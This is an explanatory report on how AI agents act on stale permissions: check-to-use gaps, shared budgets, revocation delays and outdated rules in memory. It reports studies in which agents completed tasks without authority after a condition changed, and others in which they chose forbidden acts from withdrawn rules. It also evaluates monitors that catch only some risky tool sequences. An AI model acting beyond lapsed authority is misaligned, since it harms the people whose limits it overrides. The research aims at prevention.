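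"Zanzibar: Google's Consistent, Global Authorization System" divides requests by the age of the zookie. If it is more than ten seconds old, a nearby copy of the permissions is usually recent enough. If it is newer, the request often has to go to another region. Requests with older zookies were about a hundred times as common, so most checks did not need to leave their region.

In one week of December 2018, the median delay for these local checks peaked at about 3 ms. At the peak, the slowest 5% took at least 11 ms and the slowest 0.1% at least 93 ms. Pang and colleagues report that requests needing fresher data were significantly slower. Zanzibar's availability stayed above 99.999% for three years, but this measure allows 5 seconds for a request that can use older data and 15 seconds for one that can't. The extra time is for when Spanner has to choose a new lead server, which may take 10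 seconds.

These figures are Google's own, but they come from a system handling more than 10 million requests a second, so they are much stronger evidence than a prototype's test results. They also depend on Google's database and network, so a company that collects facts from five outside suppliers should not expect a coherent answer in 3 ms.

An older but coherent snapshot is acceptable if, at worst, it lets an agent repeat something it was recently entitled to do, and if repeating it would cause little harm. Reading an unchanged document usually qualifies, but a payment doesn't, because Bob's agent shouldn't pay a supplier after Alice has removed him at 10:04, even if he was allowed to make the payment at 10:03. Speed also matters, because a person can do little with permissions that are ten seconds out of date, while an agent making 100 calls a second could make 1,000 calls before the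 change reached the server.

For most agents, the sensible approach is to set each fact's maximum age according to the action it supports, much as a zookie limits how old a snapshot Zanzibar may use for a document. An agent summarising a project could rely on a role confirmed that morning, provided that the role and the project membership overlapped in time. When an agent asks to release code, the decision point should then confirm both facts again, and refuse if either service fails to answer.

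## When the facts change between decision and execution

Facts that were true when a decision point read them can change before the agent acts. The interval between checking a fact and relying on it is the check-to-use gap, and engineers call the resulting fault a time-of-check to time-of-use error.

The problem is much older than agents. A program with an administrator's rights might check that a user may write to a file called "report" and then open "report" by name. If the user replaces the file with a link to a system file between those two steps, the program writes to the system file. An agent leaves a much longer gap between checking and acting than an ordinary program does, because a language model has to process the result of one tool call before generating the next.

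Suppose a company's travel agent finds a flight for $500 and gets permission to book it under a limit of $600. Before it books, any of these changes could make the booking wrong:

- **The object changes.** The airline raises the price to $700.
- **The policy changes.** The company lowers the limit to $400.
- **Another agent uses up a shared allowance.** The department has $500 left for travel, and a colleague's agent spends it first.

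The shared allowance is the hardest case to notice, because every agent follows the rules and nobody has edited a policy or tampered with a price.

### Objects that change between two tool calls

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for check-to-use gaps in the simulated office tasks of AgentDojo. They removed the attack tasks and those with fewer than two tool calls, which left 66. They read the correct sequence of calls for each task and found that in 56 of them, a later call relied on information from an earlier call still being true. An agent that looks for a free hour in a calendar and then books it would count, because a colleague could take the hour in between.

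The count shows that the pattern is common in office work, not that it often causes harm. Lilienthal and Hong then tried three defences:

- **Prompt rewriting.** A model rewords the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. The number of vulnerable plans fell only from 55 to 53, perhaps because the original requests were so explicit that they left little choice of plan.
- **State integrity monitoring.** GPT-4o labels, in advance, every pair of tools that could form a risky sequence. A monitor then halts the agent before it completes such a pair. It caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in AgentDojo's model answers, but only 14% in the agent's own plans.
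- **Tool fusing.** The software joins a risky pair of tools into one, so that the model does no reasoning between them. In the Slack tasks, the average gap shrank from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 seconds.

With all three defences in place, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. On 66 tasks, that is a drop from about eight runs to about five, which is too small to conclude much from.

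The 12% is also hard to reconcile with the 55 vulnerable plans. It may count only the runs that the monitor flagged, since 14% of 55 is about eight. If so, the monitor missed most of the vulnerable runs both before and after.

The shorter gap is a clearer improvement because it gives an attacker much less time to change anything. But a change is still possible within 0.07 seconds, and a fused tool gives the agent no chance to think about what it has read before the tool acts, so a "check price and book" tool would need the $600 limit built into it.

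### What later studies add

Web pages change constantly, even without an attacker. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that is about to click a spot on the Forbes homepage when an advertisement loads over it. They tested ten open-source browser agents on nine artificial pages and five real websites, and every agent failed on at least one kind of change.

Agents that click at a position on the screen failed when the layout shifted. Agents that find a button in the page's code often did better, because their click reaches the button even if it has moved. This didn't help when a ticket's price rose from $500 to $700 while the agent was planning. The agent clicked the right button, but the price was now above the user's $600 limit.

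Jiang and colleagues propose recording changes to the page while the model plans and cancelling the click if anything relevant has changed. This cuts the time in which a change can go unnoticed from seconds to around a tenth of a second, but can't eliminate it because browsers give an agent no way to freeze a page.

Agents often don't check whether the facts have changed before they act. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* reports tests in which the instructions permitted a change only while its approval, and the conditions behind that approval, still held. In 14 cases per model, a condition changed without notice, but the agent could have found out using its tools. GPT-5.6 Sol still completed the task without authority in 8 of these cases, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 9 and the smaller Gemma 4 31B in 13.

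Released products have had the same fault. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* also examines 17 security advisories for flaws in agent products, all since fixed. In five of them, an approval remained in force after something it depended on had changed. In one case, a user approved running a script, and the product would still run it after someone had rewritten it.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers and classifies only the studies by Lilienthal and Hong and by Jiang and colleagues as work on check-to-use errors. But Rashidi finds the same root cause, authorisation that is "checked once and trusted forever", in other parts of the field. Examples include permissions that outlive their subtask and tool descriptions that the agent's software checks only when it first finds the tool. Papers in these areas seldom cite each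 other, so a remedy known in one area may be missing from another.

### When the policy changes

A system that detects a policy change can easily stop an action approved under the old policy, but the new policy may still allow the agent to do what the user needs. In *Deny Without Disabling*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) therefore count two kinds of failure: actions that the system carries out although the current policy forbids them, and actions that the agents fail to complete although the policy allows them.

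One of their experiments used 240 cases for each method. The current policy allowed the required action in 120 of them.

| Basis for the agents' action | Wrong acts carried out | Authorised acts completed |
|---|---|---|
| Saved copy of an earlier policy | 120 of 240 | 0 of 120 |
| Current policy, read again | 1 of 240 | 120 of 120 |
| Current policy, read again, plus a version check | 0 of 240 | 83 of 120 |

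Agents with the saved policy got every case wrong. Reading the current policy fixed nearly all of these errors. Adding the version check prevented the one remaining wrong act but blocked 37 authorised acts, or 31%.

The version check blocked so many proposals because each needed correct references to the current policy version and to the records it came from, as well as the right answer. Only 170 of the 240 proposals had both references correct. In a related test by Zhang and colleagues, an agent correctly reported that an action was allowed, but the software rejected the action because the agent had added a stray full stop to the object's identifier.

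One wrong act in 240 is too few to measure how much safety the check adds. The check would be more useful if the policy changed again after the agents had reread it, because their second reading would then be out of date too. Losing 31% of authorised acts may be acceptable when the task is deleting live data, but for routine work it would probably lead people to switch the check off. Using ordinary software instead of a language model to fill in the version number and identifiers might avoid many of the refusals.

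A separate experiment compared two ways to recover from a refusal. Agents submitted proposals based on an old policy, and the version check stopped all of them. The agents then received a message explaining the mismatch and had one chance to correct each proposal. None of the 120 authorised acts went through after this attempt, but all 120 did when agents wrote a new proposal from the updated policy. This suggests that a system should discard an outdated proposal and start again, at least if the alternative is a single attempt at repair.

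### Two agents and one remaining credit

*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) explains the problem of shared allowances with an example. A team may spend 10 credits a day and has already spent 9. One agent asks to transfer 1 credit from Alice's account, and another asks to transfer 1 credit from Bob's.

| Time | Event | Team's total |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The decision point checks Alice's transfer, reads a total of 9 and allows it | 9 |
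| 10:00:01 | The decision point checks Bob's transfer, reads a total of 9 and allows it | 9 |
| 10:00:02 | Alice's transfer goes through | 10 |
| 10:00:03 | Bob's transfer goes through | 11 |

Each decision was correct when the decision point made it. But when Bob's transfer went through, the total that had justified it was out of date, so the system acted on a stale authorisation.

The transfers conflict because Alice's raises the team's total, which the check on Bob's has already read. Software that looks only for two operations changing the same account would miss this and let them run side by side, since one transfer changes Alice's balance and the other changes Bob's.

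Let W be the set of facts that one agent's act changes, and R the set of facts that the policy reads when it checks another agent's request. The two operations conflict if the sets overlap:

W ∩ R ≠ ∅

Here, the team's total is in both sets. Comparing only the accounts would miss it.

Waiting for a person makes the gap much longer. Suppose Alice's transfer needs a manager's approval, and Bob's agent spends the last credit during the hour the manager takes to reply. By the time the manager approves the transfer, the budget can no longer cover it. This is a stale approval, and it can happen even if the manager read the request carefully and the agent changed nothing in it.

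### Policy-state serialisability

Peng and Wu define a correctness condition for such cases, called policy-state serialisability. A system meets it if its results could have come from handling the requests one at a time, with each decision correct given the policy state at that point. The policy state is the set of changing facts that the rules depend on, such as the team's total.

In symbols, let Sᵢ be the policy state just before request i in that queue, and let P be the policy. The decision on request i must be:

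dᵢ = P(requestᵢ, facts read from Sᵢ)

If E is the effect of an allowed request on the policy state, the next state is:

Sᵢ₊₁ = E(Sᵢ, requestᵢ) if dᵢ is "allow"

Sᵢ₊₁ = Sᵢ if dᵢ is "deny"

For the two transfers, S₁ is a total of 9. The policy allows whichever transfer comes first because 9 + 1 is within the limit. S₂ is then a total of 10. The other transfer would bring the total to 11, so the policy must deny it. Allowing both fails the definition because no order makes both decisions correct.

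The queue must also produce the same effects and final state as the real events, and it must respect real time, so an operation that finished before another began has to come first. Suppose a refund returns a credit to the team at 10:00, and at 10:05 the system denies a transfer because it read an old total. The denial would be valid if the transfer came before the refund in the queue, but the real-time rule forbids that order, so the denial is an error.

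The system doesn't have to handle requests one at a time. Transfers by separate teams can run at the same time, because either order gives the same result. The definition also doesn't protect a pending approval. The system could deny Alice's transfer after the manager approved it and still meet the definition, if the budget had run out by then.

### Five ways to protect the last credit

The simplest remedy is to recheck the facts just before acting, as He and Yu's broker does with its live-state check. If Alice's transfer has already gone through, rechecking before Bob's will show a total of 10 and stop it. But both agents could recheck at the same moment, see a total of 9 and go ahead. Rechecking shortens the gap between check and action but doesn't close it, unless something prevents changes in between.

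Version comparison can stop an agent from acting on a fact that has changed since the decision. Suppose the team's total has a version number, currently 52. Each agent asks the database to add 1 credit only if the version is still 52. Alice's request succeeds and raises the version to 53, so Bob's fails and his agent has to start again with the new total. The database must compare the version and change the total in one indivisible step. The version number must also be attached to the team's total, since one on Bob's account would not have changed when Alice's request succeeded. This method works well when conflicts are rare, but when many agents compete for one budget, most of them will keep failing and retrying.

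A lock makes the second agent wait. Alice's agent locks the budget, checks it, makes the transfer and releases the lock before the check on Bob's transfer can begin. One lock for the whole company is simple but makes unrelated teams wait for each other. A separate lock for each team's budget avoids this. Holding either kind of lock while a manager spends an hour deciding would hold up every other transfer that needs it.

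If the budget and the accounts are in one database, the check and the transfer can form a single transaction. At its strictest setting, a database makes simultaneous transactions give the same result as running them one at a time. But writing such transactions by hand puts the rule inside the payment code, so changing a spending limit means changing software that moves money.

A reservation sets the credit aside before the agent spends it. The system allows a request only if:

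spent + reserved + requested ≤ limit

Alice's request passes because 9 + 0 + 1 = 10, and the system reserves 1 credit for it. Bob's then fails because 9 + 1 + 1 = 11. If the manager rejects Alice's transfer, the credit becomes available again, but Bob's agent has already been refused and must ask again. Reservations suit quantities that agents use up, such as money, stock or seats. They are less useful for a fact such as "no incident is in progress", because the system cannot ensure that it stays true.

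### How MasuGate chooses what to lock

Peng and Wu's system, MasuGate, combines locks, transactions and reservations. Its main idea is to work out from the written policy which facts need protection, so that the person who writes the policy doesn't have to program the locks. For a transfer by the research team, it works as follows:

1. A policy author writes a rule denying any transfer that would take the team's spending over the last 24 hours past its limit.
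2. The engineers responsible for the budget data declare that both the spending total and the transfer depend on a label, "team-budget:research".
3. When an agent requests a transfer, MasuGate collects the labels for everything the policy will read and everything the transfer may read or change. It locks those labels.
4. It evaluates the policy, makes the transfer, updates the total and releases the lock.

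Another research transfer has to wait, but one by the design team can go ahead because it has a different label.

Peng and Wu prove that this gives policy-state serialisability if the labels cover every fact involved. If an engineer forgets a label, MasuGate won't lock that fact, and a stale authorisation can get through. One can also get through if someone edits the budget table directly or an agent has another tool that can spend the money.

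Keeping the policy separate made it easier to change. Peng and Wu made five changes to the rules, such as adding a limit for each agent and replacing the 24-hour window with a seven-day one. These took 18 lines of policy and 4 lines of trusted code in MasuGate, compared with 22 lines of trusted code with handwritten transactions. Line counts are a crude measure, but reviewers can probably find mistakes more easily in policy text than in payment code.

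### What the locks achieved and cost

In their main correctness test, Peng and Wu used five random seeds and had 256 transfers compete for one budget with room for 50. A plain check followed by a transfer let through 79.4 transfers on average. Cedar, a widely used policy engine, let through 80.8 when the calling program supplied the budget total as an ordinary number. A single lock for everything, a handwritten transaction and both versions of MasuGate each let through exactly 50.

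This is a fair demonstration that a good policy engine can't protect a number it doesn't control. It doesn't show that Cedar evaluates rules badly or that MasuGate is better than an ordinary lock, which did equally well.

MasuGate's advantage over a single lock is that it is faster when each operation takes some time. Peng and Wu ran 512 transfers from 32 simultaneous clients across 16 budgets. The table gives transfers per second, and the figures marked "about" follow from the ratios Peng and Wu report.

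| Method | No added work per transfer | 10 ms of added work per transfer |
|---|---|---|
| One lock for everything | About 102 | 52.7 |
| Handwritten transaction | 88.8 | About 93 |
| MasuGate with transactions | 88.9 | 86.4 |
| MasuGate with reservations | Slower than with transactions | About 64 |

When transfers are almost instant, a single lock is the fastest option and the easiest to build. With 10 ms of work inside the lock, MasuGate's transactions handle 64% more transfers than the single lock, because separate teams no longer wait for each other. Calls to real services often take longer than 10 ms, so the difference could be larger in practice. But MasuGate still handles fewer than 100 transfers a second, which is slow for a payment system. Peng and Wu attribute this partly to the prototype's Python code and record-keeping.

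### Keeping an approval valid while someone decides

Reservations had more overhead than transactions in that test because no request had to wait for a person. In another test, one transfer had to wait about a second for approval, one competing request needed the same budget, and 16 unrelated transfers were ready to run.

| Method | 16 unrelated transfers | Competitor | Pending approval |
|---|---|---|---|
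| Hold one lock for everything | Wait for the approval | Waits | Stays valid |
| Release the lock and recheck afterwards | Go ahead | Spends the budget | Becomes invalid |
| Hold only the affected budget | Go ahead | Waits about a second, then gets a refusal | Stays valid |
| Reserve the amount | Go ahead | Gets an immediate refusal | Stays valid |

Rechecking prevented overspending, because the system denied the approved transfer once the money had gone. But the approver had wasted their time, and an agent that asked again might lose to another competitor.

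Peng and Wu repeated the comparison with 64 clients and up to 64 teams, making 10% of the transfers wait for approval. Every pending approval became invalid under rechecking, while none did under holds and reservations. Competitors in this test were always ready to take the same budget, so a company whose budgets are rarely near their limits would lose far fewer approvals under rechecking.

Protecting approvals also slowed other work in the largest test. With 64 teams, 12.4% of unrelated transfers went through during the one-second wait under reservations, and 7.5% under holds. Only 18.0% went through under rechecking, so much of the delay came from overloading the MasuGate prototype. With eight teams or fewer, all unrelated transfers went through under all three methods.

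A real manager may take hours to respond instead of a second, so a reservation should expire. Otherwise, an agent could tie up a team's whole budget by requesting purchases that nobody approves. One working day might be reasonable for a large purchase but too long for the last seat on a flight.

### The purchasing test

Peng and Wu also compared MasuGate with two agent-governance toolkits, Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and Omnigent, on simulated purchasing. Each of 256 workflows chose an item, checked the agent's daily cost, the team's budget and the stock, sometimes waited for approval, then placed an order. The most heavily used team had 1,000 units left in its 10,000-unit budget, enough for one order. A script made all the choices, so no language model took part.

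| System | Orders placed | Valid orders | Orders based on stale facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's toolkit | 71.6 | 59.0 | 12.6 |
| Omnigent | 107.6 | 66.2 | 41.4 |
| MasuGate with transactions | 70.6 | 70.6 | 0 |
| MasuGate with reservations | 70.6 | 70.6 | 0 |

These figures are averages over five runs. Microsoft's toolkit never exceeded an agent's daily cost limit, because its built-in cost control checks the limit and charges the agent in one step. It made decisions about team budgets and stock before the database changed, and those decisions went stale. In every run, one team and one item exceeded their limits.

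Omnigent exceeded all three kinds of limit. On average, 19.2 of its 20.8 approvals lost their basis, compared with 2.6 of 14.2 for Microsoft's toolkit.

The results depend heavily on how Peng and Wu connected the toolkits to the database. A developer could avoid many of these errors by putting either toolkit's check in the same transaction as the order. The test is therefore better evidence about a common way of connecting toolkits than about the toolkits themselves. Peng and Wu also designed MasuGate and chose a workload with scarce budgets, where stale facts do the most damage. Using a script made the runs comparable, but the test doesn't show what would happen if real agents retried after a refusal, split an order into parts or chose another supplier.

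### When the effect is in an outside service

All of MasuGate's tests kept the budget and the effect in one database, but many consequential actions take effect elsewhere. If an agent uses the last of a travel budget to buy a ticket, the company can lock its own budget but can't include the airline's booking system in the same transaction.

Either order then carries a risk. If the company records the spending first and its software crashes before contacting the airline, the budget shows spending on a ticket that was never bought. If it buys the ticket first and then crashes, the budget doesn't show the purchase, and another agent may spend the same money. Keeping the budget locked until the airline replies would be safer, but the airline might take a minute or never answer.

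Peng and Wu suggest a procedure for this, but leave its design and testing to future work. For the ticket, it would go roughly like this:

1. Reserve the money.
2. Save a lasting record of the intended purchase with a unique identifier.
3. Send the airline the request with that identifier, so that repeating the request can't buy a second ticket.
4. If the airline confirms, count the money as spent. If it refuses, release the money. If the outcome is unknown, keep the money set aside until someone finds out.

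The airline has to recognise repeated identifiers and answer questions about past requests. Even then, the procedure protects only the company's budget. The fare could still rise between the agent's last price check and the purchase.

A conditional request can deal with a change in the fare. The agent asks the airline to sell the ticket only if it costs $600 or less, and the airline checks the price as part of the sale. This works well where a service offers it, because the same system checks the price and makes the sale. However, the airline can check only the facts it holds, so it can't tell whether the company has changed its travel policy or whether another agent has spent the budget.

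*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* describes a way to connect facts held by two services. The service that holds the approval issues a single-use reservation for one exact change to one version of an object. The service that makes the change checks the reservation and uses it up in the same step. The reservation also has an expiry time, which limits how old the approval can be. If it lasts for time τ and each service's clock is within ε of the correct time, then:

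time from issue to use ≤ τ + 2ε

With a 30-second reservation and clocks accurate to one second, the change can happen up to 32 seconds after the approval service last checked. An ordinary reservation stays usable until it expires, even if the approval no longer holds. A shorter expiry reduces this risk but causes more legitimate requests to fail when the network is slow. Both services must support the scheme, so it suits two departments of one company better than a company and an airline.

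An agent can remedy some actions afterwards. Database researchers have long split lengthy tasks into steps, each with an action that compensates for it if a later step fails. An agent that books a flight and then finds that the hotel is full can cancel the flight, perhaps for a fee, but it can't take back an email that someone has read or a password that it has published.

Where a service offers no conditions, reservations or cancellation, a company can still keep its agents from competing for the same allowance by dividing it in advance. If two agents each have their own 5 credits, neither can spend the other's, so no check on one depends on what the other does. However, one agent may run out while the other still has credits it doesn't need.

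## Withdrawing permission that has already been given

A company sometimes has to revoke an agent's permission, which means withdrawing it before it expires. For example, an employee may leave, a contract may end, or a risk signal may suggest that an attacker controls the agent. The company can update its central record quickly, but the agent may hold a token that services accept without checking that record. Revocation has no effect until those services stop accepting the token.

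### Four ways to end a permission

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) compares four methods by how many operations an agent can still carry out after the issuer withdraws its credential. The unit of time is a simulation tick, and v is the number of operations the agent carries out per tick.

| Method | How it works | Most operations after withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The credential stops working after a fixed time T | v × T |
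| Notice | The issuer tells every holder to stop, and the message takes time d to arrive | v × d |
| Lookup | The agent's software asks the issuer, at intervals of c, whether the credential is still good | v × (d + c) |
| Operation limit | The credential works n times and then needs renewal | n |

Suppose a sales agent updates customer records at 100 operations per tick, and its credential lasts 60 ticks. If the company withdraws permission just after issuing the credential, the agent can still carry out 100 × 60 = 6,000 operations. A limit of 50 operations per credential would reduce that to at most 50.

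The operation limit is the only one of these bounds that doesn't depend on the agent's speed. If the agent has used k of its n operations when the issuer withdraws permission, it can perform at most n − k more, though a faster agent will perform them sooner. Once they are used up, the agent has to ask for a renewal, which the issuer refuses.

Lower limits send more traffic to the issuer. Parakhin estimates that 2% of operations need a renewal request with a limit of 50, compared with 10% with a limit of 10.

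### What the simulation found

Parakhin, who works for the identity services vendor Okta, tested the methods in a simulation. The table gives the average number of unauthorised operations over ten runs.

| Method | One fast sales agent | Ten payment agents | Five agents that start misbehaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | 6,000 | 29.9 | 2,950.8 |
| Notice | 500 | 14.9 | 108.0 |
| Lookup | 2,400 | 35.3 | 10.8 |
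| Operation limit | 50 | 32.3 | 16.0 |

The sales agent's results add little to the formulas, because the agent acts at a constant rate and no messages are lost. The result for lookups doesn't quite match its formula. With the scenario's network delay of 5 ticks and a lookup every 23 ticks, the bound is 100 × (5 + 23) = 2,800. Parakhin's prediction of 2,400 uses a delay of 1 tick for lookups but 5 for notices.

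The lookup in this simulation is also a weak version of the method. If a service checked with the issuer before every operation, the only requests to go through after a withdrawal would be the few it had already checked. This is the complete mediation that Saltzer and Schroeder called for, and it requires a network request for every operation.

In the payment scenario, each agent acted in only about half of the ticks, and the operation limit did slightly worse than expiry. In the last scenario, credentials lasted 3,000 ticks but the simulation stopped after 300, so none expired. Parakhin's claim of a 184-fold improvement over expiry therefore depends heavily on a very long credential lifetime.

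### Where an operation limit falls short

The limit applies to each credential separately, so an agent with 20 credentials, each good for 50 operations, can carry out 1,000 operations. Ten such agents can carry out 10,000. Parakhin acknowledges that the total across a chain of agents can vary, even though each credential stays within its own limit.

In the simulation, each agent counts its own operations, but a compromised agent would ignore the count. The services that accept the credential would have to do the counting instead, and if there are several, they need a shared counter, much as copies of He and Yu's broker need a shared record of used certificates.

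A bigger problem is that one operation may do all the harm. Parakhin concedes that the limit caps the number of unauthorised operations but not their effect, and that an attacker could use the remaining ones to do the most damage. The paper cites the deletion of Jason Lemkin's database as an instance of the revocation problem, but it is a poor example because nobody had revoked the agent's credential. A limit of 50 operations would also still have allowed the agent to delete the database.

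A slow agent exposes the opposite weakness. If an agent makes one call a day, a limit of 50 leaves its credential usable for seven weeks after withdrawal. Parakhin concludes that agents making more than about ten calls a second should not hold time-limited credentials at all, but there is no need to choose. A credential with both limits allows at most:

min(n, v × T)

For a payment or a deletion, n should probably be one, with a fresh check each time.

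### How long withdrawal takes in practice

In Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID, an access token lasts one hour by default, according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation*. Services such as Exchange and SharePoint can also receive notices of critical events, such as a disabled account or a changed password, and then reject a token before it expires. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) explains that these notices are necessary because the token's signature and lifetime are still formally valid after the issuer has withdrawn access.

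The table gives the longest delays that Microsoft states, and what they would allow an agent making one call a second.

| Change | Stated delay | Calls in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Critical event, with notices | Up to 15 minutes | 900 |
| Account deleted, with expiry alone | Up to 1 hour | 3,600 |
| Access policy, where Microsoft has sped up updates | 2 hours | 7,200 |
| Group membership, or other access policy changes | Up to 1 day | 86,400 |

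The one-hour figure comes from Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* page for Azure DevOps, its service for managing software projects. These figures are upper limits, and Microsoft aims for near real time after a critical event. For comparison, He and Yu measured a maximum revocation delay of 5.2 seconds for their broker, a prototype under their own control.

The slowest row in the table, removing someone from one group, matters most for least privilege because it is more precise than disabling the whole account. Removal can take a day, while disabling an account takes minutes. Administrators who can't wait can end all of that person's sessions, but the person will then have to log in again.

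Microsoft lets tokens last up to 28 hours in sessions that use notices, because it no longer relies on expiry to end access. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) cautions that longer lifetimes aren't necessarily good. If a notice never arrived and nothing else ended access, the service might accept the old token for the rest of the 28 hours. Under the previous lifetime, it would have expired within an hour.

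Software identities, the closest match to agents, get less coverage than people. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) discusses an August community post about "instant revocation" for service principals, the identities that applications use in Entra ID. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, this applies only to requests to Microsoft Graph, its interface to Microsoft 365 data, and excludes managed identities, which Azure creates and manages for software. The supported revocation events are disabling the identity, deleting it, and Entra ID rating it as high risk, but not removing one of an agent's permissions.

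### A delivered notice is not yet an enforced one

Revocation notices can fail without the sender being able to tell. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, set up eight gateways, each between an agent's calls and its tools. Two receiving programs each passed revocation notices to four of the gateways. The researchers then blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways.

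The blocked receiver still acknowledged each notice and stored it safely, so the issuer's records showed a successful delivery, but the receiver's four gateways never received the revocation. Of 225 calls that should have failed, 112 went through and changed files or database rows, compared with none when the connection worked.

Liu and colleagues had assigned exactly 112 calls to those gateways, so the 112 does not estimate how often this happens. The experiment shows that a system can report success while half of its gateways accept a revoked permission. A receiver can also collect pending notices itself, but this did not automatically correct the problem because the issuer no longer counted this notice as pending.

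Liu and colleagues also ran an unmodified agent, using GPT-4.1 mini, and revoked its permission after its first tool call. With working gateways, it made 31 further calls across 20 runs, all of which failed. With the fault, it made 344 further calls, which caused 145 changes. The agent completed only 4 of 60 tasks across the whole experiment, so the totals might differ for a more capable one.

The remedy is to wait for confirmation from every gateway, not just from the receivers, and then watch for effects over a stated period. Liu and colleagues built a monitor that does this. Once the monitor records an unauthorised effect, a late confirmation can't erase that record. The monitor covers only the gateways and calls on its list, so a gateway left off the list would not affect the result.

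### Work that continues after the credential is gone

Work may continue after permission is withdrawn, even if every gateway enforces the withdrawal perfectly. Suppose Maria manages a company's marketing with an agent. The agent has queued a newsletter for 11:00 and given a sub-agent a separate credential for buying advertisements. It also sends work to a translation agent that serves Maria's colleague Tom. When Maria leaves her job at 10:00, the company revokes her agent's token and shuts the agent down.

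The newsletter may still go out, because the email service accepted the job while the token was good and might not check it again. The sub-agent has a separate credential that may still work. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, set out what each usual sign of success leaves open:

| Sign | What it establishes | What may still act |
|---|---|---|
| The task service confirms cancellation | It accepted a request to stop | Sub-tasks, prepared changes and messages already passed on |
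| The agent's program exits | One program has stopped | Remote tasks, queued jobs and scheduled triggers |
| The issuer revokes the token | The issuer no longer recognises that token | Derived credentials, saved permissions and accepted jobs |

*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes a scheme called Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials, in which a sub-agent's credentials depend on regular proof that its parent agent is still running. If the parent stops sending this proof, the sub-agents lose their authority within a limited time. This would stop the advertising agent soon after Maria's agent shuts down, provided the clocks and keys work as assumed, but the newsletter would need a separate remedy.

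Revoking permission takes more care when people share an agent. *VERA* (2026) points out that established revocation methods cancel credentials, not individual delegations. Cancelling the translation agent's credential would stop Tom's work as well as Maria's. Leaving it active might let Maria's jobs continue under Tom's authority, even though he never asked for them.

### Closing every path from one grant

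Zhu and Wang propose a protocol for establishing that one original grant of authority, which they call a root, can cause no further effects. They call this state root-scoped quiescence. Other work may carry on, as long as it doesn't depend on that grant. For Maria, the protocol would go as follows:

1. **Retire the grant.** At 10:00, a central ledger raises the epoch of Maria's grant from 7 to 8. From then on, nobody can issue or extend authority under epoch 7. In the same indivisible step, the ledger fixes the list of systems to check and of work in transit between them.
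2. **Find the work that depends on it.** This includes the newsletter, the advertising agent's credential and Maria's translation jobs. The test is which grant each job actually uses, not which grants it could have used.
3. **Put up fences.** Each service that can cause an effect starts refusing anything under epoch 7. The email service's fence goes up at 10:00:03. When the newsletter comes up for sending at 11:00, the service refuses it.
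4. **Account for hand-overs.** Every piece of work that one system has sent to another has a unique number, and there must be a record that the recipient accepted it, refused it or let it expire. Otherwise, both systems could truthfully report that they have nothing outstanding while a message is travelling between them.
5. **Collect signed reports.** Each system reports its fence, any unfinished work, and receipts for acts it accepted before the fence went up.
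6. **Combine the reports.** The result is "Quiescent" only if every report is complete and all the hand-overs match. Known unfinished work gives "Not-Quiescent", and missing or conflicting evidence gives "Indeterminate".

The ledger can't put every fence in place at the instant it retires the grant. If the email service accepts a message at 10:00:01, before its fence is in place, the message still goes out. The protocol doesn't undo such actions, but it does require the service to issue a receipt showing that it accepted the message first.

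A translation job can continue if Tom's authority alone is sufficient. The system rechecks the job under Tom's current grant and switches it to that grant in one step, without letting it do more than it was already going to do. If the job needed approval from both Maria and Tom, Tom's grant isn't enough and the job has to stop.

### Tests and assumptions

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol on 17 cases using a local program with simulated effects. Several cases used the same situation, in which a job already scheduled under the old grant tries to act after a cancellation request:

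| Response | Runs | Late act |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the task | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Cancel it and retire the grant, with no fence | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancel it, retire the grant and put up a fence | 2 | Refused in both |

The fence also worked after a restart and against a program that had loaded old data before the grant was retired. This is good evidence about the mechanism, because everything else about the late act was the same and only the fence stopped it.

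All 17 cases gave the expected results. A separately written checker agreed with these results and rejected all 44 records that Zhu and Wang had altered to hide violations. But Zhu and Wang wrote the protocol, the cases and the checker themselves, and they didn't test any real email service, queue or agent platform.

The protocol depends on eleven assumptions, nine for safety and two to ensure that it eventually finishes. The most demanding is that the list of systems covers every path by which the grant could cause an effect. Each system must also be able to put up a fence and list what it has already accepted. If an outside service can do neither and offers no other sound evidence, the result stays "Indeterminate" however long the company waits.

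Many companies would probably see that answer often, since they can't make an airline or an advertising network install a fence. It is still more useful than a false assurance, because someone who sees it can phone the advertising network, whereas a "token revoked" message might have led them to stop looking.

### Withdrawn rules in an agent's memory

An agent can also keep acting on a withdrawn rule because the rule is still in its memory. Many agents save facts in a separate store and retrieve the relevant ones for each task. Some of these stores mark an outdated fact as invalid instead of deleting it, which preserves a history for auditors.

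Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether that mark makes any difference. They gave five memory systems an old rule and its replacement. In one example, the old rule let a single reviewer approve a software release and the new rule did not. They then asked an agent using the memory system an ordinary question and recorded whether it chose the action that the new rule forbids. The tests covered nine scenarios and nine models.

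In two of the set-ups, the store returned the withdrawn rule every time and ranked it above its replacement. The mark showing that the rule had been withdrawn didn't reach the model, which received two contradictory rules and nothing to indicate which was current. Agents chose the forbidden act in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%). The rate ranged from 15.0% for Grok-4-Fast to 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and more capable models were not consistently safer.

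| Defence | Forbidden act chosen |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Instruct the model to ignore outdated facts | 37.2% |
| Check the chosen act against current policy | 18.1% |
| Remove marked facts before the model reads anything | 0% |

The instruction had little effect because the model didn't know which fact was outdated. Removing marked facts worked perfectly here, but only because the facts had been marked.

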